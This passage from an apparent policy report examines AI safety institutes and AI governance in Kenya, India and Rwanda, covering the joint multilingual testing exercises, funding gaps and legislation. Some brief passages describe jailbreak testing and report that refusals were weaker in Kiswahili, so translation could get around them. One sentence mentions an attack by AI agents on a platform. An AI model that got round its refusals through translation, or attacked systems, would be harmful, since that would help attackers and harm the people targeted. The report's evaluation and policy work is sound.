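Singapore led the next exercise, in early 2025, mainly to develop a common method for testing whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

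The institutes took 699 English prompts from existing test sets. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Translating the full set into nine languages would make 6,291 prompts. The institutes reported more than 6,000, and some languages had only part of the set.

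Singapore gave both models the prompts, and a separate AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Singapore then sent the answers and a marking guide to the other institutes, whose staff judged the answers again in their own languages. Where a person and the AI judge disagreed, the person's verdict counted. Japan and Australia also ran the models themselves, in Japanese and Mandarin. Kenya's documented role was to mark the Kiswahili answers.

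Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Protection was weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. In Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied some of the harmful instructions anyway. Invented or meaningless text was also more common in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The institutes concluded that people still needed to check the AI judge, especially on answers with mixed signals, so software could not reliably replace the Kenyan markers.

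The results are only indicative, because they come from one run per language and most languages had few markers. Vij and colleagues also did not disclose which model produced which results. A Kenyan ministry could learn from the exercise that Kiswahili safeguards need attention, but not which of the two models to choose.

#### The test of agents

The exercise published in July 2025 tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models acted as agents in the Kiswahili tests and two others judged them. Some of the simulated users were openly malicious. Others meant no harm but gave ambiguous or risky instructions, or made requests that could do damage if the agent carried them out carelessly. For example, a clerk might ask an agent to email a spreadsheet without noticing that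 it contains customers' identity numbers.

Kenya did more this time. Adan and colleagues report that Kenyan researchers built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and marked the Kiswahili data, and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Kenyan staff co-authored the report, but there is no record that they ran any of the models. Singapore and Britain led the main testing, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

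### Whether taking part builds skill at home

Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, money and access to models. They also distinguish setting a test's rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from supplying tasks under others' rules. Kenya supplied tasks and language skills, while other members set the rules and ran the models. Adan and colleagues call this arrangement "extractive collaboration". They applied their framework to twelve African evaluation projects and found that groups that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure had at most partial independence.

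"Extractive" seems a harsh word for an exercise that credited Kenyans as co-authors and released its test data publicly. Kenya's team moved from marking answers to designing tasks within months, and designing a good fraud task requires some understanding of how an agent can go wrong. But co-authorship doesn't show that a team could run an evaluation alone. Adan and colleagues rely on published documents and acknowledge that the division of work doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the agent test independently.

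Kenya could settle much of this by repeating the language test at home. The models, the prompts and Singapore's testing software are all publicly available. If the Kiswahili set was complete, two models would produce

$$699 \times 2 = 1{,}398 \text{ answers}$$

One person could mark them in about 70 hours, assuming three minutes each. The team would also need an engineer to run the tests and a suitable server or rented computing power. A published report that named the models would be good evidence that Kenya had gained skills it could use without the Network's help, and it would give ministries something to act on.

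### What the larger institutes should share

Network members agreed in San Francisco to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate", so each institute decides what is appropriate. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American institutes decide by asking whether the information includes a company's secrets, and whether a leak could threaten national security or help someone build more capable AI.

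If the answer to both questions is no, Thurnherr proposes that institutes share the information by default, including evaluation software, standards for testing and managing risk, definitions of AI incidents, and lessons about how to run an institute. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, early research, forecasts, and the results of tests on models already released. They would normally withhold the results of pre-release tests, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, and access to unreleased models, though they might share some of this with individual allies.

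Thurnherr argues that sharing helps the British and American institutes too. Other institutes could take on some of the research, and companies would face fewer conflicting demands. But developers could stop cooperating with an institute that leaked their secrets, and every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. If each of $n$ recipients independently has a probability $q$ of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is

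$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With an invented 2 per cent risk for each of the eight other members, the total is about 15 per cent.

Under this proposal, Kenya would get many of the tools it needs to build an institute, but usually no early warning about a dangerous model. A compromise would be to share the warning without the method. For example, Britain could tell Kenya that a forthcoming model is unusually good at attacking a certain kind of banking software, but not how testers got it to do so. Even this would need the developer's trust, because the warning would reveal something about an unreleased product.

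### A strategy without a budget

Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 aims to turn the country from a consumer of AI into a net exporter of home-grown systems, according to the International Science Council (2026), a worldwide body of scientific organisations. The council also reports that most of Kenya's money for AI research comes from foreign grants and multinational companies.

The government has not set aside money for the strategy. In late 2026 the digital ministry told members of parliament that the 2026/27 budget had no specific funding for developing, regulating or implementing AI, according to The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. The ministry said it would approach the Treasury and development partners. It may still be paying some officials who work on AI from its general budget, but an institute could not plan its hiring without dedicated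 funding.

Public bodies already use AI despite the funding gap. The tax authority has a chatbot that helps people file returns on WhatsApp, and the health ministry uses AI to help detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. A small evaluation team could begin with these systems.

### The AI Commissioner bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in February 2026, would have given Kenya a powerful regulator. Earlier that month, the High Court issued an order in a case about the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI, according to iAfrica's *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes*.

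The bill would create an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the office could inspect premises and systems, demand information, summon witnesses and impose fines. Courts could punish the most serious offences, such as deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment, with a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $38,000 at 130 shillings to the dollar), two years in prison, or both.

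| Task | What it would require | What the bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and audit AI systems | Engineers, lawyers and investigators | No staff number. Pay follows the advice of the state salaries commission. |
| Classify systems and register high-risk ones | Specialists in fields from health to farming | The commissioner can delegate powers to existing regulators. |
| Run sandboxes | Staff to supervise each trial | Priority for products that meet national needs |
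| Teach the public about AI | Trainers across 47 counties | Partnerships with schools, counties and ICT hubs |
| Pay for all of this | A reliable annual budget | Whatever the National Assembly allocates, plus grants and donations |

The estimate of 14 to 25 staff for AI supervision in Serbia would be very low for Kenya, which has about eight times as many people. Delegation would help, because the central bank already knows how to inspect lenders. The donations are more worrying, because multinationals pay for much of Kenya's AI research. The commissioner would need strict rules against accepting money from companies the office regulates.

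The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October 2026. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the committee found the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young industry. Many Kenyan AI companies are start-ups that adapt free software for farming, health or lending. A fine of 5 million shillings could close one of them but would have little effect on a multinational.

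In December the committee formally recommended that the Senate not proceed, saying legislation should wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). No vote by the full Senate has come to light. The ministry planned to send its draft policy to Cabinet by the end of 2026 and begin work on a new bill in January 2027. That leaves little time to pass a law before the 2027 general election, even though members of parliament are especially worried about faked videos during the campaign.

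The committee's decision is some evidence against purely symbolic adoption. The senators seem to have expected the law to affect companies, and they objected to how it would do so. A government that wanted an AI law only for show could have passed this one and left the commissioner without staff.

### The capacity test

| Question | Kenya |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Founding document for a safety institute: not found. The AI Commissioner exists only in a bill that a Senate committee wants to shelve. |
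| Money spent | No dedicated AI funding in the 2026/27 budget. Spending by an institute: not found. |
| Technical staff in post | Kenyan researchers contributed to the joint tests. Staff list: not found. |
| Published technical output | Kiswahili work in two joint reports. An evaluation run by Kenya alone: not found. |
| Decisions changed | Not found. |

Although Kenya's legal basis is no stronger than Serbia's or Ukraine's, it has contributed to published evaluations, which neither of them appears to have done. This doesn't fit the usual picture of symbolic adoption, because Kenya has done some of the work with almost no visible structure. But the work has no budget or permanent posts, so a new envoy or minister could easily let it stop.

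### Whether the safety agenda overlooks African harms

Even a well-funded Kenyan institute might study the wrong problems if it copied Britain's. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes between risks that come from what a model can do and risks that come from how people use it. Safety institutes concentrate on the first kind, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Orembo argues that many of the harms Africans experience are of the second kind, and that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause them. Her view may influence Kenya's rules, since she sits on the technical committee developing the country's AI policy.

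One of her examples is credit scoring that excludes informal workers. Suppose a lender's system approves 70 of every 100 salaried applicants but only 20 of every 100 market traders. If the traders who get loans repay as reliably as the salaried borrowers, the system may be treating the lack of a payslip as a sign of risk. An evaluator would need the lender's records to find this out, and testing whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests would not reveal it.

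Orembo describes digital identity programmes that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse. If a clinic or welfare office accepts only a digital identity, a person whom the system fails to recognise could lose access to care or money. The risk depends on how often the software makes mistakes, whether an official can overrule it, and how long an appeal takes.

Her third concern is language. She cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". The Network's Kiswahili tests partly address this concern, but their prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, so a model could do well on them and still mistranslate a prescription.

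Orembo also argues that many safety measures assume other institutions work. A company's report on its own system protects people only if a journalist, regulator or court can act on it. She wants the African Union to run a regional safety institute, because few of its members could afford a sophisticated one of their own. Such an institute could pool specialists and test AI systems in African languages, but it would still need national authorities to obtain records from lenders and welfare offices.

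An institute without legal powers can test a language model, but a lender can refuse to give it loan records. The AI Commissioner proposed in the bill would have the power to demand them. If the Senate shelved the bill, Kenya would lose the part of its plans best suited to the everyday harms that Orembo describes. The country's Data Protection Act offers some protection in the meantime.

### Why frontier risks still matter to Kenya

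Orembo accepts that frontier risks are legitimate concerns. Schwab and colleagues argue that these risks "land globally" even though a few companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. For instance, a model's training largely determines whether it will generate sexual images of children, but someone can use it to make them in any country it reaches.

AI can also harm Kenya even though few Kenyans use it. At a meeting at Daystar University in September 2026, researchers presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which assesses the scientific evidence on AI. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes the report's finding that criminals and groups linked to states increasingly use AI in cyber operations. The report also found that less than 10 per cent of people across Africa use AI. Low use limits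 some harms, but it wouldn't protect a Kenyan bank from an attacker abroad using AI.

This is a good argument for Kenya to take frontier risks seriously, but a weaker one for spending its limited money on a British-style laboratory. Kenya can't make a foreign developer delay a model's release, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their findings. Kenya would probably gain more from securing its banks and public services, and from using its membership in the international network to ask for timely warnings.

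Testing models in Kiswahili helps address both kinds of risk. Kenyans need to know whether a health chatbot gives safe advice in their language. And if a model refuses to help with a cyberattack in English but complies in Kiswahili, an attacker anywhere can use translation software to get around the refusal. Developers therefore have their own reason to want Kenyan testers, which could give Kenya some influence in negotiations over access to their models.

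## India: an institute spread across existing universities

India announced an institute in January 2025 but was still outside the Network more than a year later, whereas Kenya joined before it had an institute. India has more to build on than Kenya, including many strong engineering universities and the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme worth 10,372 crore rupees (about £940 million at 110 rupees to the pound). The government decided to divide the institute's work among universities, companies and research groups instead of building a new laboratory.

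### From proposal to announcement

India took part in the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not endorse the Seoul statement of intent on safety institutes. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued that an Indian institute would keep the country involved in international talks, and that national testing capacity could help it fend off burdensome regulation. Sahiba (2024) added in *India’s AI Safety Institute* that India could have the first such institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between rich and poor countries.

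In October 2024 the IT ministry consulted technology companies, universities and civil society groups. People familiar with the meeting told Hindustan Times (*Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*) that the institute would identify harms and help set standards, but that none of its frameworks would be binding. Some participants wanted a university to house it to keep it reasonably independent.

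That December, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of parliament, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would select its members. The ministry's written reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (MeitY, 2024), described the whole IndiaAI Mission, including the 27 places that would get data laboratories, but answered neither question.

The minister announced the institute the following month. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser described the institute's purpose as research on AI risks that used Indian data and suited the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. In November 2025 the government released its AI Governance Guidelines, a set of seven principles and many recommendations. One principle is "innovation over restraint", according to The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious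 vision, but uneven road ahead*. The Guidelines make the institute responsible for research, standards and cooperation with international bodies.

### What the government wanted

The government's documented aims were to deal with AI risks in Indian conditions and to avoid stifling innovation. Officials have also said they want international influence, though not specifically as a reason for the institute. In July 2025 the ministry presented hosting the next AI summit as continuing India's leadership in global AI discussions, according to LatestLY's *India to Host AI Impact Summit in February 2026*. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said India should help shape AI safety rules instead of leaving them to the United States and China.

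The government may have created the institute to have something to show at summits, though this is only an inference. The timing fits, since the minister announced the institute shortly before the Paris summit, which India co-chaired, and the Guidelines came out three months before the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. But the ministry had been consulting since October 2024, and it did not advertise for a director until three months after its own summit. Officials may have wanted a working institute whether or not foreign visitors were coming, or an announcement may have been enough for the summit, so there was no hurry to hire anyone.

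### How the hub and spokes work

The hub is part of IndiaAI, the unit that runs the mission for the ministry. The hub decides what the institute works on and divides the work among partners. Each partner sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" to do its share. IndiaAI called for partners in May 2025 and later extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July.

Applicants had to show expertise in AI and have the necessary infrastructure. Companies also had to be at least 51 per cent owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin, and could not be subsidiaries of foreign corporations. These ownership rules stop a foreign developer from testing its own models as a partner, but they also exclude some experienced researchers, such as those in Microsoft's Indian laboratories. The grants website fundsforNGOs lists seven areas of work, including safety research, law and ethics, and testing. The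 hub divides the work according to each partner's expertise, its proposals and the make-up of its cell.

The mission funds the work through grants. Apart from the cells, it has funded 13 projects under its "Safe and Trusted AI" programme. It chose eight in 2024 from more than 2,000 proposals (*IndiaAI Mission selects eight projects to enhance ethical AI development*) and five in 2025 from more than 400 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Of the first eight, one at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur is about making a trained model "unlearn" material, and one at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur is about reducing bias in health care systems. A third, ParakhAI, is a free toolkit that would let people affected by an algorithm help audit it.

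The call for partners has no rule on who owns the results or who may publish them, and refers applicants to the terms of the grant. Those terms could decide whether the public ever sees a bad result. A university would normally want to publish, while a ministry that is promoting Indian AI models might prefer to wait. A foreign developer might refuse to cooperate unless it could check the text for trade secrets. A standard clause could let the hub delay publication for security reasons, for example by up to 60 days, but not block it.

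### Compared with one laboratory

A distributed institute should cost less to start than a central laboratory like Britain's. The universities already have buildings, computers and researchers, so the government pays only for the additional work. The institute also avoids some of the competition with AI companies for staff, because professors can contribute without leaving their posts. But professors also have to teach and write papers, which limits their time for the institute, and the doctoral students who run the tests eventually graduate.

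India's many languages are a particularly good reason for this design. Abhishek Singh, who led the IndiaAI Mission, pointed out at the New Delhi summit that India has 22 official languages, while most tests of AI models are in English. A university in Assam or Tamil Nadu can find native speakers on its own campus, but a laboratory in Delhi would have to recruit them for every language.

Setup has been slow, although the design should also have made it quick. The ministry took four months to call for partners and 16 to advertise for a director. Digital India Corporation's May 2026 advertisement, *Director*, lists settling the institute's scope, establishing the partnerships and recruiting the staff among the director's duties, which suggests that very little of the hub-and-spoke network was operating by then. Even a complete network might be slow to respond to a model like Claude Mythos, because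 the hub would have to divide up the tests and agree terms with each cell, while a central laboratory could reassign its own staff the same day.

Security is harder with many sites. If each cell had a 2 per cent risk of leaking a secret, the invented figure used earlier for sharing between institutes, ten cells with the same secret would have a combined risk of about 18 per cent. A developer would therefore have good reason to refuse them an unreleased model. India could avoid much of the problem by keeping unreleased models at one secure site and giving the cells only public models, but that site would need its own permanent technical staff, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

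India has a way to get early access to the models it funds. In November 2026 the ministry unveiled three models that two Indian companies had developed with the mission's support, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The mission could make testing before release a condition of its grants. It would then be judging models it had financed, so someone outside the mission should have the right to publish the results.

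### Money, staff and output

*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the mission's budget by programme. Safe and Trusted AI gets 20.46 crore rupees (about £1.9 million) over five years, or 0.2 per cent of the total. The mission's allowance for overheads and contingencies is five times as large. Britain's institute receives £1.9 million roughly every ten days.

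The programme's £370,000 a year has to pay for the 13 projects as well as the institute. The ten-person office described earlier would cost £2 million a year at British salaries. If Indian staff cost a quarter as much, the office would still need about £1.06 million a year, or £610,000 if the government supplied all the computing free.

Computing is probably the easiest part for India to supply. The mission offers researchers subsidised graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, at 65 rupees an hour, and Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80 per cent of them are idle. Renting eight for a week would cost

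$$8 \times 168 \times 65 = 87{,}360 \text{ rupees}$$

or about £800. That should be enough to put thousands of questions to many of the models that anyone can download.

These are allocations. The mission as a whole spent only 19.25 crore rupees in the year to March 2025. The government budgeted 2,000 crore for the next year, then cut that to 800 crore. These figures don't include separate accounts for the institute.

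| Question | India |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | A minister's announcement. Founding order: not found. Enforcement powers: none. |
| Money spent | 20.46 crore rupees allocated to the whole safety programme. Spending by the institute: not found. |
| Technical staff in post | Researchers at the institutions that hold grants. Director or technical staff employed by the institute: not found. |
| Published technical output | Thirteen projects under way. Completed project, released tool or evaluation of a frontier model: not found. |
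| Decisions changed | Not found. |

The institute's legal status is unclear even in official statements. The 2025 call for partners said the ministry had established it, but in October 2026 Shrivastava still referred to its future "formal constitution", after which he expected to fund more projects. The only other relevant vacancy found was from January 2026, when Digital India Corporation (2026), the ministry's body that hosts IndiaAI, sought an assistant manager to monitor projects and report on them. Applicants could have a degree in engineering, economics, public policy or business, so this was an administrative job.

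Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions). His university holds one of the mission's first grants, so his criticism comes from inside the programme. Rudra Chaudhuri writes in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that work on Indian benchmarks is under way, but that no Indian body exists solely to test the models released to Indian users. He wants a scientist of high standing to lead the institute and warns against making it another administrative unit inside a ministry, though it has so far been little more than that.

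Unlike many aspiring states, India has no shortage of engineers. The delay seems to come from the ministry's priorities, since it has built up a large stock of processors over the same period.

### Are voluntary measures enough?

The case for voluntary measures in India is that strict rules would burden young companies and could quickly become outdated. The Guidelines recommend working out which risks existing laws cover, then amending the laws to fill any gaps. Regulators can try out arrangements with companies in the meantime. This sequence resembles Ukraine's, and it makes sense if officials use the time to collect evidence on what goes wrong.

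Companies may still do very little. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the IT company Cognizant, said at the New Delhi summit that "there is no penalty of not being safe". The summit's main voluntary agreement, the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, has the same weakness. In it, AI companies promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual tests. Singh himself asked how to secure compliance. A working institute could at least have published which companies kept their promises.

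The government now seems to be moving towards regulation. In April 2026 it created a group of ministers and senior officials to coordinate AI policy, and a separate expert committee to advise the group. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* reported that the group was planning legislation. In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the government had decided how to regulate AI and would issue a consultation paper the next month, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. Participants at the 2024 consultation had expected the institute's research to inform any later regulation, but the government appears to have made at least the main decision without it.

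### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Research groups launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Its five founders are Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, both in India; the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa; ITS Rio in Brazil; and International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, the head of Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that civil society groups can see harms that laboratory tests miss.

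The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety Peace and Security* describes the group as independent and led by civil society. The group also has links to the Indian government. Singh said it grew partly out of his team's discussions with Aneja, and Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, sits on the government's expert committee. This small professional circle fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of professional networks. These links could help the group's findings reach ministers, but could also make it awkward to publish a harsh report on an Indian system.

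Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records five projects planned for the first year:

- tests of AI models in several languages;
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in a database of incidents;
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems;
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on jobs;
- an assessment of whether AI health tools help doctors and other staff.

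The guidance for buyers may be the most useful of these, because a government that can't regulate a foreign developer can still refuse to buy its product.

No budget or list of funders for the group has been found. The Global Center on AI Governance names Meta, Google and the Gates Foundation among its own research partners, so readers of any future evaluation will want to know who paid for it. The group is young, and its results are still to come. In May 2026 Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* announced a Global South AI Safety Report on how people build and use AI systems and what risks arise, but no published edition has been found. At the launch, Ravindran warned that several similar networks were starting at once and would need to coordinate.

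### Adaptation or retreat?

*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, by the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi, compares safety institutes in 11 jurisdictions, including Britain, the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya. It concludes that countries in the Global South may not be able to reproduce the existing institutes fully, because they have less money and less say in international AI safety work. It also warns that richer countries' recent shift from safety to innovation could do more damage in places where biased systems and low digital literacy are pressing problems. It recommends that new institutes adapt to local conditions, give outside groups a role in governance and choose carefully where to spend their resources.

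The study, supported by a German political foundation, compares the institutes' governance structures, objectives and functions. This comparison helps with designing an institute but is less useful for judging which ones work. The study's recommendations could also conflict, because consulting with companies, universities and civil society takes staff time, and a centre with one project manager has little of it.

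The best argument for a local definition of safety is that some dangerous failures are local, like the mistranslated antibiotics in Orembo's example. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave another example at the New Delhi launch. A pregnant woman whose waters break may need urgent care, but the local phrase for waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that misses the meaning could fail to send her to hospital.

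A local definition of AI safety becomes a problem if an institute uses it as a reason to ignore risks from abroad. On paper, India's institute does not ignore them. Its mandate includes preparing for "next-generation AI systems", and its director is supposed to oversee model evaluations. But the titles of its first eight projects concern bias, privacy, explanation, auditing and similar subjects, and none mentions cyberattacks or biological weapons. When Shrivastava argued in October 2026 that AI needed guardrails, he cited two frontier risks, Claude Mythos and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

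Still, the choice of subjects is a smaller problem than the lack of tests. India could reasonably leave most work on biological weapons to better-equipped institutes and concentrate on how models behave in Hindi, Tamil or Assamese. But it would then have to publish test results that name the models, and so far there is no sign that the institute has tested any.

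## Rwanda, Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh: AI policies written with donors and companies

India designed and funds its own AI safety institute. Rwanda, Ghana and Bangladesh, by contrast, worked on AI policy with UN agencies and Germany's development agency, and Google reportedly put money into Nigeria's strategy. A national AI policy or strategy, usually approved by the cabinet, sets out what the government wants from AI and which bodies will be responsible. It creates few legal duties, so its effect depends on the money and staff that follow.

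### How outside help produces a policy

The process often begins with an assessment of the country. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021 and asked for a tool to show each government how ready it was to follow the Recommendation. UNESCO launched the tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, in December 2022.

According to UNESCO's *Metodologia de Avaliação de Prontidão* (2023), the Portuguese edition of the instructions, an independent consultancy or research organisation does the assessment with a national team that includes officials, academics, companies, civil society groups and UNESCO staff. They answer questions about law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. Some questions are only about whether a document exists, while others are about whether the national AI strategy has a budget, a detailed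 implementation plan and a body in charge, and whether anyone has evaluated its results. A government that answered the latter honestly would learn much of what the capacity test is meant to reveal.

The contractor then writes a country report. When UNESCO advertised for a contractor in Ukraine, it wanted an organisation to oversee the research and lead the writing of a report to inform the national AI strategy. Officials, companies and civil society groups review the findings at a validation workshop. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Uganda's Ministry of ICT, describes one such workshop in Kampala. UNESCO and the government use the report to agree a roadmap.

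The ministry then drafts the policy, often with foreign advisers. GIZ, the German federal development agency, supports ministries with this work through an AI programme called FAIR Forward. The ministry consults companies, universities and other government bodies, revises the text and sends it to the cabinet.

Governments do not always complete UNESCO's readiness assessment before adopting an AI policy. Rwanda's cabinet approved its policy only four months after UNESCO launched the tool, and the drafters had made their own assessment. Ghana launched a strategy in October 2023, but CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy* describes a later assessment, supported by the European Commission, as preparation for a "forthcoming" strategy. Bangladesh came closest to the intended order. A draft of UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*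 (2025) was ready in April 2025, the UN Development Programme published its *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) that November, and the government released its policy early in 2026.

### Rwanda: who pays after the cabinet approves?

According to *The National AI Policy* (2023), a public summary from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, the ministry and the utilities regulator, RURA, developed the policy with help from GIZ, The Future Society (a non-profit policy group) and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which belongs to a World Economic Forum network. More than 120 people took part in eight workshops. The process produced 14 recommendations and a five-year plan with more than 70 activities, each with a lead institution.

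The documented help from GIZ and The Future Society was with developing this policy. Carrying it out required years of salaries, computers and usable data, and the government had funding for very little of that when the cabinet approved the policy in April 2023.

#### The $76.5 million estimate

Chowdhury and Das put the policy's cost at $76.5 million over five years and write that Rwanda had mobilised $1.2 million as of 2023. Both figures appeared in The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, in May 2023. The newspaper's wording was more cautious: at least $1.2 million was "already funded or budgeted". The $1.2 million was therefore a minimum, reported within weeks of the policy's approval, and some of it may only have been a budget allocation. The ministry's summary mentions a budget but gives no costs, so it can't confirm either figure. If the newspaper was right, the identified funding covered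 at least

$$\frac{1.2}{76.5} \approx 1.6\%$$

of the plan.

Much more money has arrived since. The Gates Foundation initially committed $7.5 million over three years to the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which helps develop and deploy AI tools. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* reports that the hub's funding has more than doubled, and *Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation* (Njoya, 2026) puts the total at about $17 million. That equals 22 per cent of the policy's estimated cost, but the hub's projects are not necessarily part of the policy. There is no known funding of comparable size for supervising or testing AI systems.

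Rwanda at least estimated what its policy would cost. Paul Kimumwe, writing for the African digital rights group CIPESA, finds that most African governments that have an AI strategy, or are preparing one, give no budget or cost estimate for it. He names Kenya as the exception, with a strategy that would cost 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion) over five years. That is some 15 times Rwanda's figure, and the Kenyan government has not set aside the money either.

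#### Did the Responsible AI Office open?

Rwanda's drafters recommended setting up a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry during the policy's first year. The office would coordinate the plan, monitor progress and lead three of the plan's first six activities, so a delay in opening it would hold up other work.

Chowdhury and Das wrote in April 2026 that the office had not yet opened, but Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at the ministry, told The New Times in June 2024 that the ministry had already established an AI office. *The National AI Policy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists the office among the bodies responsible for the policy but describes its duties in the future tense.

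Both accounts could be true if the ministry had called a few officials its AI office without providing the staff or mandate that the drafters intended. The ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, supported this interpretation when she told The New Times in June 2026 that several institutions worked on AI, "yet none holding a single mandate" to lead the effort nationally. Even if the office existed, then, it had not taken on its main job of coordinating that effort.

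The government has since chosen a different institution, a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the cabinet approved on 8 June 2026, six weeks after Chowdhury and Das published their article. According to allAfrica's *National AI Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026), President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials on 27 October to run its operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. The head of operations, Olivier Twagirayezu, had already run AI projects as director of the Scaling Hub. There is no public record yet of engineers or evaluators at the agency, and it is unclear what will happen to the Responsible AI Office.

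Ingabire called the agency the country's "central engine for AI implementation", and its mandate combines AI ethics and safety with investment, skills and commercialisation. It may therefore be reluctant to publish a test that would stop a project.

RURA could be a more independent check. According to iAfrica, the policy authorises it to act against systems that breach the country's AI ethics guidelines. But the ministry's summary lists milder tasks for RURA, such as promoting the guidelines, updating them every three years and starting sandboxes. A regulator usually needs a statute to impose penalties, and no statute giving RURA such powers over AI has been found.

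### What Rwanda did build

Rwanda has made more progress on the conditions for using AI than on supervising it. Chowdhury and Das report that the share of people using the internet rose from 26 per cent in 2020 to 62 per cent in 2024. The AI policy was adopted more than halfway through this period, so it can't have caused all of the increase, but few of its projects would reach rural Rwandans without wider internet use. Rwanda has also had a data protection law since 2021.

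AI was already used in health care before the cabinet approved the policy. In 2023 nurses at Babyl, a telephone and online medical service, used an AI tool that suggested questions for patients and helped decide what care they needed. Babyl had 2.6 million registered patients and handled up to 4,000 consultations a day. Its British parent company, Babylon, became insolvent later that year, which shows the danger of relying on one foreign supplier for a public service.

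Skilled staff are still scarce. In allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language. He found two people, both fully booked for the year. His account is anecdotal, but UNDP (2026) also lists limited advanced AI talent among Rwanda's obstacles, along with fragmented data and high computing costs.

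The government's long-term answer is the Rwanda Institute of Computing, part of the University of Rwanda, which will offer advanced degrees in AI and cybersecurity. The institute was due to open in September 2026, according to KT Press' *University of Rwanda Launches AI Degree Program* (2026). Its graduates could eventually staff the agency if it can compete with private employers. Ingabire has said that 70 per cent of the AI policy is about skills, according to Nkurunziza's *Rwanda’s AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* (2026). Rwanda has started to carry out this part of the policy, but three years late, and it needed people with these skills to carry out the rest.

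### Ghana and Bangladesh

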